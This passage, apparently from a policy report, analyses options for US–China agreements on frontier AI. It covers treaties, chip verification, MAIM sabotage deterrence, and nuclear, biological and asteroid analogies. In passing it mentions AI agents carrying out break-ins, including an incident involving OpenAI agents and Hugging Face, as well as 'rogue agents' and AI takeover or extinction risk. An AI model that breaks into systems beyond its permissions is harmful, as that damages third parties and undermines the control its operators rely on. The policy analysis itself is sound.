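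Governments would also want to know when the treaty would end. The MIRI team suggests lifting the restrictions after researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems and a closely monitored international project can proceed carefully. Until then, the treaty would have to survive changes of leadership in both countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that great powers might have little material reason to comply and might do so mainly to protect their reputations.

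### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals might restrain each other without signing anything, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They wrote that no superpower would stand by while another turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would threaten to disable the rival's project, first by secretly disrupting training runs, then by open cyberattack and finally by bombing data centres. A government that expected this would not start such a project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine MAIM as a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

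MAIM needs no treaty or inspectors, but each side must be able to see how close the other is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. The gaps in verification would affect spies as well as inspectors. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

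Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a rival's project really is about to produce superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would recognize it 80% of the time, but they would also raise the alarm over a harmless project 10% of the time. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

A government that attacked after every alarm would therefore hit a harmless project about seven times in ten, giving its rival strong reason to strike back. But waiting for certainty might mean acting too late. These numbers are invented, but the problem gets worse as real breakthroughs become rarer or harder to recognize.

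The threat could also speed up the race it is meant to stop. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block the attack, which gives countries a reason to move quickly and secretly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related point with a formal model in which the winner dominates everyone else completely, so the loser has no credible way to retaliate afterwards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that as companies protect their projects better against hacking, governments would have only missiles left to threaten with.

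Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM by arguing that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that adding stabilizing measures is better than pretending otherwise. They may well be right about how frightened governments behave. But a government could accept their prediction and still not know when to attack, and its rival could still doubt that the attacks would stop.

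Sabotage is easier to defend as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one. MIRI's draft treaty would allow it only to stop prohibited work on superintelligence, and the attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and what would end the attack. The accused government could also invite inspectors to prove its innocence.

### The seven options compared

| Option | Is it binding? | Need for verification | Effect on the race | Does any part exist in December 2026? |
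|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods without bargaining | No | Very low | Makes systems safer but leaves both sides racing | The governments have agreed to talk, but have announced no technical session |
| Confidence-building measures | No | Low; each side may want to check individual notices | Makes accidents less likely to escalate | They have agreed to an incident channel, not yet known to be working |
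| Limits on particular uses or capabilities | Usually | From low to very high, depending on the limit | Rules out some dangers; the race continues elsewhere | The non-binding nuclear statement of 2024 comes closest |
| Coordinated slowdown | It could begin as a political promise | High | Slows both sides | No; individual companies have paused some work |
| Conditional treaty | Yes | High, and it must start before any danger appears | Changes little until a trigger, then stops the model concerned | Only in companies' own policies |
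| Treaty against superintelligence | Yes | Very high, and worldwide | Ends the race to superintelligence | No |
| Deterrence by sabotage | No; there is no agreement | No inspectors, but excellent intelligence | Could stop the race or make it faster and more secret | Both countries can carry out cyberattacks, but neither has publicly adopted the doctrine |

### Do modest steps lead to stronger ones?

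Supporters of nearly every option say that smaller steps lead to larger ones. Sheehan hopes that parallel work will lay a more solid foundation. Even the MIRI team, which wants to stop development as soon as possible, describes a path that starts with a joint declaration and limited sharing of information. The two governments would then exchange confidential reports, test ways to check how chips are used and negotiate limits. The team presents this as one possible route, not a prediction.

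Modest steps can also take the place of stronger ones. Once a dialogue exists, leaders can point to it when asked what they are doing about AI. Meanwhile, chips spread to more owners and verification gets harder. Beijing might be content with talks alone if Kuo is right that it aims to "keep talking", and so might an American administration that does not want limits.

A step is more likely to lead to further agreement if it produces something that a later agreement would need. Talks that end with a shared replication test, a definition of an incident or a tested monitoring device would shorten the next negotiation. The September texts promise only an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", which could take place every year without producing anything of this kind. The governments could guard against this by giving each meeting a task, such as running the same test on one open model and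 comparing the results.

The two governments also do not have to finish one stage before starting the next. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that they could pursue regulatory cooperation separately from the technical exchange. Engineers could therefore compare tests while diplomats negotiated limits, and a quarrel between the diplomats would be less likely to end the technical work.

Some preparation needs no agreement. The MIRI team recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now, pay for research on verification and avoid building secret data centres. These steps would keep a stronger agreement possible if an accident later changed minds in Washington and Beijing. Without them, both governments might want to stop after an accident but have no way to check that the other had done so.

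### Are two countries enough?

Whether an agreement needs other countries depends on its purpose. The two governments can compare tests or warn each other about incidents on their own. They could probably also slow down by themselves for a while. The MIRI team estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, it thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A slowdown by the two countries could therefore provide about the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. A halt lasting decades could not work without the rest of the world.

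Control also depends on other countries, because governments cannot track new chips without help from Taiwan and the Netherlands. The MIRI team expects that the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country with security guarantees, access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions. Scholefield and colleagues describe another proposal, by Robert Trager and others, under which countries that met international standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that did not. If the United States and China both took part, most other countries would find it expensive to stay out.

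Many governments would still resent the terms. The MIRI draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with only the United States and China as its first members. Other countries could suggest changes to the treaty but could not vote on them, and they could face sabotage or military strikes even if they never signed. A larger council would make the treaty harder to change quickly but easier for India or France to accept.

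The number of countries in an agreement matters more when models are released openly, because a developer in a third country can build on a released model instead of starting from nothing. If American and Chinese companies kept releasing their best models openly during a slowdown, the next competitor could catch up in less than a couple of years. The two governments would therefore need a common rule for open releases, and at present they have nearly the opposite. The Center for American Progress reports that Washington's unpublished testing arrangement exempts Chinese open models, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

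China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization as a place for other countries to meet. MacCarthy and Schonander still described it as a proposal in mid-July 2026, but by September the Center for American Progress was quoting Xi's speech at its launch. In the speech, Xi promoted openness, which many people took to mean China's open models, and called for human control of AI. The think tank calls the organization Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's international initiative on AI supply chains.

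The organization could help developing countries take part in decisions about AI, but the United States is unlikely to make an agreement with China through it. Trump opposes "globalist regulation", and American officials would be wary of a body that Beijing founded. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, presents the same problem for China because it left China out. If each country builds rules with its own partners, companies could face two sets of tests and two definitions of a dangerous model.

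The two governments could avoid that without merging the groups. They could agree on a test and an incident notice form, publish both, and let each group adopt them. A laboratory in Brazil or Singapore could then run one test that Washington and Beijing would both accept.

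## The comparison with nuclear weapons

Many proposals for an AI agreement borrow from nuclear history. Chip registers resemble the accounts governments keep of uranium, and the sabotage doctrine MAIM adapts mutually assured destruction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology.

People who make the comparison may be claiming that AI could be as destructive as nuclear war, or that the methods used to control nuclear weapons would also work for AI. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

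### Equal danger does not mean equal remedies

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known version of the first claim on 30 May 2023. Its one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

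The statement ranks dangers but contains no proposal for controlling them. It names pandemics and nuclear war in the same sentence, although the vaccines and disease monitoring that governments use against pandemics would not work against missiles.

The signatures also don't show how large the risk is. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%. MIRI expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Even if Bremmer is right that AI will cause crises rather than extinction, some of the methods used to control nuclear weapons could still help with the smaller dangers.

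### The Baruch Plan and mutual vulnerability

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, starting with the mines. No country could have used its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and set up controls later. On 30 December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

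Scholars disagree about which cause mattered most. Hatz describes one study that blames growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

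Some current American proposals resemble Baruch's. Amodei wants to protect the American lead while seeking coordination with China. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a US-led global AI body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should join a body led by their main competitor.

China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, since its models are only months behind American ones. But the United States and China do not yet have the mutual vulnerability that made the NPT possible in 1968, when each superpower could see the other's missiles. A runaway AI system might endanger both countries today, but that gives them a reason to cooperate only if both believe it. Bremmer writes for GZERO Media that Beijing worries less about doomsday than about AI weakening the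 Party's control or helping foreign spies. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

The dispute over who should move first is easier to resolve. Washington and Beijing could start their obligations on the same day, or divide them into small matching steps, so that neither had to give up its advantage before the other acted.

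### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders said in 2023 that superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA". They wanted an international authority to inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the idea in New Delhi in February 2026, stressing that the agency should be able to respond quickly to changes (quoted in Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In July he argued that rival powers had already found ways to govern dangerous technologies together. SiliconANGLE (2026), which reported his argument, responded that data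 centres are harder to inspect than enrichment plants.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did much of their job in North Korea, which joined the agency in 1974, later expelled them and left in 1994. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* points to the case as a failure of the agency, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the first inspections found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Diplomats then failed to stop it from building a bomb. An AI agency could likewise report a violation, but it would need governments to act on the report.

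The IAEA is also an awkward model for an agreement between the United States and China. The NPT lets five countries, including both of them, keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to acquire any. An AI agreement would have to limit the two leading countries. The closer precedents are therefore the treaties in which Washington and Moscow restricted their own arsenals.

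The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, is the most encouraging nuclear precedent. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each country told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors visited to count and measure them. Inspectors also watched the gates of a few missile factories. Earlier agreements, beginning in 1972, had relied on satellites because the Soviet Union feared spying and refused any inspections.

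The INF Treaty eventually failed. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of secretly developing and testing a banned missile, and withdrew in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate. Trump also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. An AI agreement between two countries could face the same objection if a third country caught up.

### What inspectors can count

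A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and impossible to copy. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon. It aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, far above the 25% needed to deter cheating in the small-danger game.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are easier to control in one way, because their supply chain, as Baker points out, is more concentrated than that of uranium. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling. If the plutonium requirement fell by two-thirds every year, as the computing requirement does in the faster estimates, eight kilograms would become 0.9 kilograms after two years and 33 grams after five.

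Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect. A worldwide network, designed to have 300 sensor stations, detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that trained experts can validate such measurements independently. By contrast, researchers who study a model's internal workings cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive. Two governments could therefore agree on how many chips they had found and still disagree about whether a model was dangerous.

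Even nuclear inspectors missed a great deal when they had to rely on what governments declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while under the IAEA's standard inspections, which were not designed to look for undeclared sites. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Other countries learned how advanced the programme was only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Governments then negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to many more places. Baker finds that inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

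A register of declared chips would repeat the original mistake of nuclear inspections if inspectors had no right to visit a suspicious building that was not on the register. That right is easier to include in the first agreement than to add later. By 2021, more than 20 years after the Additional Protocol became available, 132 countries had it in force alongside a standard inspection agreement. For 60 of them, the IAEA had still not finished checking for undeclared activity.

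The overall record is better than these failures suggest. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons after promising under the NPT not to acquire them, and none of them obtained any while still in the treaty. He concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, at least for training that uses thousands of specialized chips. That outcome would require secure ways to check chips at an acceptable cost without exposing companies' secrets, and an early inspection system that governments could strengthen later.

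Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on an opened missile while a soft cover hid the design. A confidential test of an AI model would also try to protect secrets during an inspection, though software gives inspectors much less to see. Baker did most of his study as a contractor for OpenAI, whose leaders proposed their agency soon after the study appeared. He later led the RAND paper on verification, which is more cautious about today's chips.

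### A danger that everyone has seen

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed what an atomic bomb does to a city. AI has had no comparable event. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* argues that this makes it hard to win public support for lasting controls, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language version. The essay says that although the break-ins by AI agents alarmed Washington, they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives.

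A visible catastrophe might not be enough to produce an agreement either. The Baruch Plan stalled 16 months after Hiroshima, and governments took more than two decades to agree on the NPT. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program led to the Additional Protocol in about six years, without a nuclear catastrophe. When the program was discovered, the IAEA already existed, its inspectors could explain what had gone wrong, and governments were used to receiving them.

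A serious AI accident would therefore be more likely to produce good rules if the two countries already had a working dialogue and some experience with inspections. Baker's history supports starting with an incomplete system. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then expanded to all declared nuclear facilities, and began looking systematically for secret ones in the 1990s.

### Private companies and civilian uses

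Governments built nuclear weapons and still guard them, whereas private companies build most frontier models and make money by getting as many people as possible to use them. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should receive protection similar to "surety", the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. But she questions whether that is possible when companies distribute the models so widely.

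Gibbons also compares the people in charge. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone but must win an election and can face impeachment. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might help someone attack millions of people, but answers mainly to investors. Gibbons wants binding oversight of every company because she does not think goodwill is enough.

The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear power plants, so private ownership does not rule out international inspections of AI. But governments first need authority over their own companies. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. An AI agreement would also need some assurance that American and Chinese companies would face equal burdens. A similar concern arose during the NPT negotiations,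 when countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their energy companies at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection.

A deeper problem is that civilian uses of AI are hard to separate from dangerous ones. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium containing about 3–5% uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs around 90%, so inspectors can allow the fuel and look for the weapons material. AI has no such gap, and a limit strict enough to remove a dangerous skill such as hacking could also remove much of what customers pay for.

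The NPT offered countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal to apply the same bargain to AI. Member countries would regulate frontier models, share the benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed outside. This might attract smaller countries, but Washington now treats China as one of the countries to restrict. Beijing would have little reason to help run such a system unless joining gave it access to something it cannot buy now.

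The argument over chip sales shows how misleading the comparison can be. Amodei said at Davos in January that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called this "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy", according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's Nukes To North Korea AI Chip Analogy*. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that at Stanford he called it "stupid" to compare Nvidia's processors with nuclear weapons.

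Huang sells the chips and Amodei competes with the Chinese companies that want them, so neither is neutral. Huang is right that a chip is not a weapon and has many harmless uses. Uranium is not a weapon either, but governments control its sale because of what a buyer could make with it. Equipment for enriching uranium would be a fairer comparison, though it would not settle how strict the controls should be. Huang also wants American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other, which someone could support whether or not they agree with him about chips.

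### Decisions and accidents

Nuclear deterrence is meant to influence a decision. A leader who expects retaliation has a reason not to launch. OpenAI did not decide to attack Hugging Face, so a threat to retaliate could not have prevented the attack directly. It could only have given OpenAI a stronger reason to isolate its agents properly.

Nuclear strategists worried about accidents too. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's picture of two enemies with matches in a room full of petrol. Neither would deliberately start a fire that killed them both, but each could make an accident more likely by provoking the other. Kluth thinks this describes AI better than stable deterrence does. AI also has more chances for accidents, since a warhead spends nearly all its life in storage while companies run millions of copies of their models every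 day. An AI agreement should therefore put more effort into preventing accidents than into threatening punishment.

The most useful nuclear precedent is cooperation on safety. Hatz summarizes research by Jeffrey Ding on when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed to. Simple ideas were easier to share than complex technology, which required engineers to work closely together. That could expose secrets, so it demanded more trust. For AI, Washington and Beijing could start by sharing ways to isolate a test network, which they can explain without describing any model. Methods for changing how a model behaves would be harder to share, because engineers might have to reveal how they had trained it.

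### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying precedent. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provides no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto over any action against itself.

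The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments had suspected a violation for years, but they could not inspect the laboratory to prove it.

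Biology is hard to monitor for some of the same reasons as AI. Researchers use similar equipment to make vaccines and weapons, a small laboratory can be dangerous, and a tiny sample can grow into a large supply. Likewise, anyone who obtains the files of a finished AI model can copy them, but training a frontier model still requires a large amount of scarce hardware.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Training a frontier model | Copies of a finished model |
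|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count an essential input? | Yes, mostly | No | Partly, while training needs many chips | No |
| Is it easy to reproduce in secret? | No | Yes, once someone has the organism | No, but it gets cheaper every year | Yes |
| Who has it? | Nine governments | Possibly a few governments; many civilian laboratories have similar equipment | A few companies | Anyone, if the model is open |
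| Can inspectors separate civilian from dangerous work? | Often, by enrichment level | With difficulty | Only by testing the model | Only by watching how people use it |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons during large training runs, and biological weapons once a model has spread. As training becomes cheaper, it too will become more like biological weapons. Treaties based on nuclear inspections would be most useful before a dangerous model exists.

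The incentive to cheat may be stronger for AI than it was for biological weapons. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, partly because it saw little military use for them. Neither Washington nor Beijing thinks that about AI. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban even though the United States had already given up the weapons voluntarily, so an unverified promise to hold back the most valuable AI systems would be even less reliable.

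### Nonproliferation or resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nuclear nonproliferation as a model for AI. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they treat AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, whose effects spread slowly as people and organizations adapt. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they think that stopping the technology from spreading is infeasible and that trying to would probably do harm.

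*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls were very burdensome but at least partly enforceable, because a weapon depends on enriched uranium. The main techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and competitors can match the best models within months. To keep a capability scarce, governments would have to license releases, restrict open models and perhaps limit where researchers could travel. A cheaper way to train models could still defeat all of those controls at once.

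Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Governments could pay experts to find software flaws, help hospitals and power companies repair theirs, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that when computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, people responded with better software and faster repairs rather than restricting access to computers. They admit that the American government has been slow to invest in such protection.

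Their claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is too strong for frontier training, which still needs thousands of chips, but much more convincing for models that anyone can download. They accept that holding back a model for a while can give defenders time to prepare.

An example with invented numbers shows why delay and resilience work best together. Suppose a new model can find dangerous flaws in hospital software, and defenders repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After a three-month delay, 51% of the flaws are left for attackers. After six months, 26% are left. If defenders repaired 40% each month, 22% would be left after three months. Doubling the repair rate would help slightly more than doubling the delay, and it would not require Chinese companies to hold back similar models. But the delay would only postpone the attacks if nobody used it to repair flaws.

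Other writers object to calling AI a normal technology. Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI should be grouped with nuclear weapons rather than electricity because it poses systemic risks and requires coordination. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right but argues that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

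If that objection is correct, resilience has limits. Better passwords and faster repairs would stop some rogue agents as well as human criminals, but they might not stop a system far more capable than its defenders. MIRI's case for preventing such a system from being built is stronger. The United States and China can begin to address the dangers of current models with repairs that need no treaty. For example, fixing a flaw in widely used software protects hospitals in both countries.

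## The comparison with an asteroid

People who compare AI to an asteroid usually want to show that rivals have a reason to cooperate. They argue that Washington and Beijing would work together to deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, so the two should also work together against AI that could kill everyone. The argument has serious gaps, but the United States and China already belong to a working asteroid warning system with open data and agreed thresholds, and parts of it could be useful for AI.

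### Tegmark's asteroid

The best-known version comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who asked readers in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He would expect a rapid effort to deflect it. About half of AI researchers had given AI similar odds in a 2022 survey, but he saw mostly denial, mockery and resignation in response.

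Under the heading "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", Tegmark answers people who oppose a pause because of China. He thinks the race to superintelligence is probably a "suicide race" that neither country can win. This gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but he does not claim that they will. Rivals do not cooperate in *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film he took his title from. The American government calls off a mission to deflect a comet so that a company can mine it. China, Russia and India, cut out of the profits, try their own mission, which fails.

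Tegmark repeated the comparison in an interview with TIME that September. Campanella (2024) used it to argue instead that an intelligence able to marginalize humanity is as plausible as a future asteroid strike. In September 2026, Common Dreams quoted the argument about rivals without the asteroid comparison: "the interests of all the countries are aligned" on preventing an AI takeover.

### How asteroid warnings work

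Observatories around the world send their measurements of an asteroid's position to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. Three centres then independently calculate the chance of an impact and post their results online. NASA runs one in California, and the other two are in Italy, one run by the European Space Agency (ESA) and the other called NEODyS. Anyone else can do the same calculation. *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* (Kennedy, 2025) describes how a private foundation did so with open-source tools, so that others could repeat its work.

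Astronomers rate the danger of an asteroid on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. Level 3, for example, means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction.

Two groups endorsed by the United Nations handle the response to an asteroid threat. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of space agencies, plans missions to study or deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out when each step should begin.

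| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The 1% threshold is a compromise between alarming people too easily and warning them too late. The 20-metre limit is fairly low because an object about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people.

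NASA coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025, according to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025). Two astronomers from China's national observatories attended that meeting, and a Russian astronomer sits on the committee. China's space agency belongs to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which ESA chairs. Since 2011, US law has barred NASA from working directly with Chinese government bodies without special approval, but SMPAG's *Meeting #22 (Jan 2024)* (2024) lists both NASA and China's space agency as present. Rivals can therefore exchange technical information through a larger group even when direct contact is restricted.

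The United States and China cooperate less on deflection. R&D World reports that China plans to hit an asteroid with a spacecraft and observe the result, much as NASA did in 2022. The possible use of nuclear explosives is so sensitive that the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) agreed only to collect public reports on the subject, according to its 2021 overview.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

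On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, later named 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers thought it was 40 to 90 metres wide. At the larger end of that range, it could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the point of impact, according to IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025).

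| Date | Estimated chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | The telescope in Chile found the asteroid |
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | The three centres agreed that it had reached level 3 on the Torino scale |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN sent its first formal warning outside an exercise |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG decided that it was too early to recommend missions |
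| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA), 2.3% (NEODyS) | The estimates peaked |
| 20 February | 0.28% | New observations took the chance below the warning threshold |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN sent the all-clear |

The UN's space office passed the warning to member states on 30 January. Warnings sent this way also reach countries that cannot track asteroids themselves (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025).

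The rise to 3% was not a mistake. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on a line a million kilometres long, and Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on that line. The chance of an impact is 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If another measurement shortens the line to a stretch that misses Earth, the chance falls to zero.

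The three centres did not always agree. Around 21 January, NASA's estimate was 0.5% and ESA's was 0.99%, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025). The centres compared which observations each was using and how reliable it considered them, but kept their own methods of calculation. Having several centres also helped when wildfires closed NASA's laboratory in California for much of January. The Italian centres carried on, and one NASA analyst worked from his home in Idaho.

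SMPAG put off planning missions even though the chance of impact was above its 1% threshold and the asteroid was probably wider than its 50-metre threshold. Borzych explains that the thresholds are guidance, not orders, and that the agencies expected to lose little time by waiting until the end of April or May for more data. They were right, but waiting carried little risk in this case because the possible impact was nearly eight years away.

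### Odds that nobody can measure

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, according to Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*.

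If astronomers gave those odds for an asteroid big enough to cause extinction, the odds would exceed every threshold in the warning system. But Hubinger's figure rests on his judgment of how future models will behave, how fast they will improve and whether researchers will find a way to control them. It does not come from measurements that a scientist in Beijing could repeat. Hubinger knows a great deal about how models fail, but someone equally well informed could arrive at 1% or 50%.

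Surveys collect many such judgements, but the results are still not measurements of the risk. The 38% figure that MIRI cites comes from a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A separate group was asked about the chance of this happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. An outcome cannot be more likely to come from one cause than from all causes together, so the answers must depend partly on the wording or on who was asked. The survey also predates the models and break-ins of 2026.

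Astronomers can also check their methods against real impacts. In October 2008 they found a small asteroid about 20 hours before it reached Earth and correctly predicted that it would enter the atmosphere over Sudan. Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction from AI that way, so Bremmer has reason to call the argument for extinction vague. The risk could still be large, but one government cannot show another that its estimate is right.

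### An asteroid that pays

Unlike an asteroid, advanced AI is something people build and sell access to, and some may hope to rule the world with it. An asteroid's arrival date is also fixed unless governments deflect it, whereas dangerous AI could arrive sooner because companies and countries are racing to build advanced AI, which leaves less time to prepare.

A closer comparison would be an asteroid full of valuable metal that several companies are towing towards Earth. Each promises to park it safely in orbit and says a rival would tow it anyway. Governments would quarrel about who should own the metal and whose engineers could be trusted. But the companies could stop towing, an option that astronomers tracking a natural asteroid don't have.

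Even an ordinary asteroid could divide governments. The possible impact sites for 2024 YR4 lay in a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, so neither the mainland United States nor most of China was at risk. A deflection that was too weak could have moved the impact from one country in that band to another. Washington and Beijing have never had to share the cost or danger of a deflection mission. Their cooperation over 2024 YR4 shows that they can exchange data and warnings when doing so requires them to give up almost nothing.

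Defenders of the comparison can reply that it concerns the two countries' common interest, not how anyone calculates the odds. Tegmark accepts that superintelligence could bring enormous benefits if people can control it, but he argues that an uncontrolled system would be a disaster for both Americans and Chinese, regardless of who built it.

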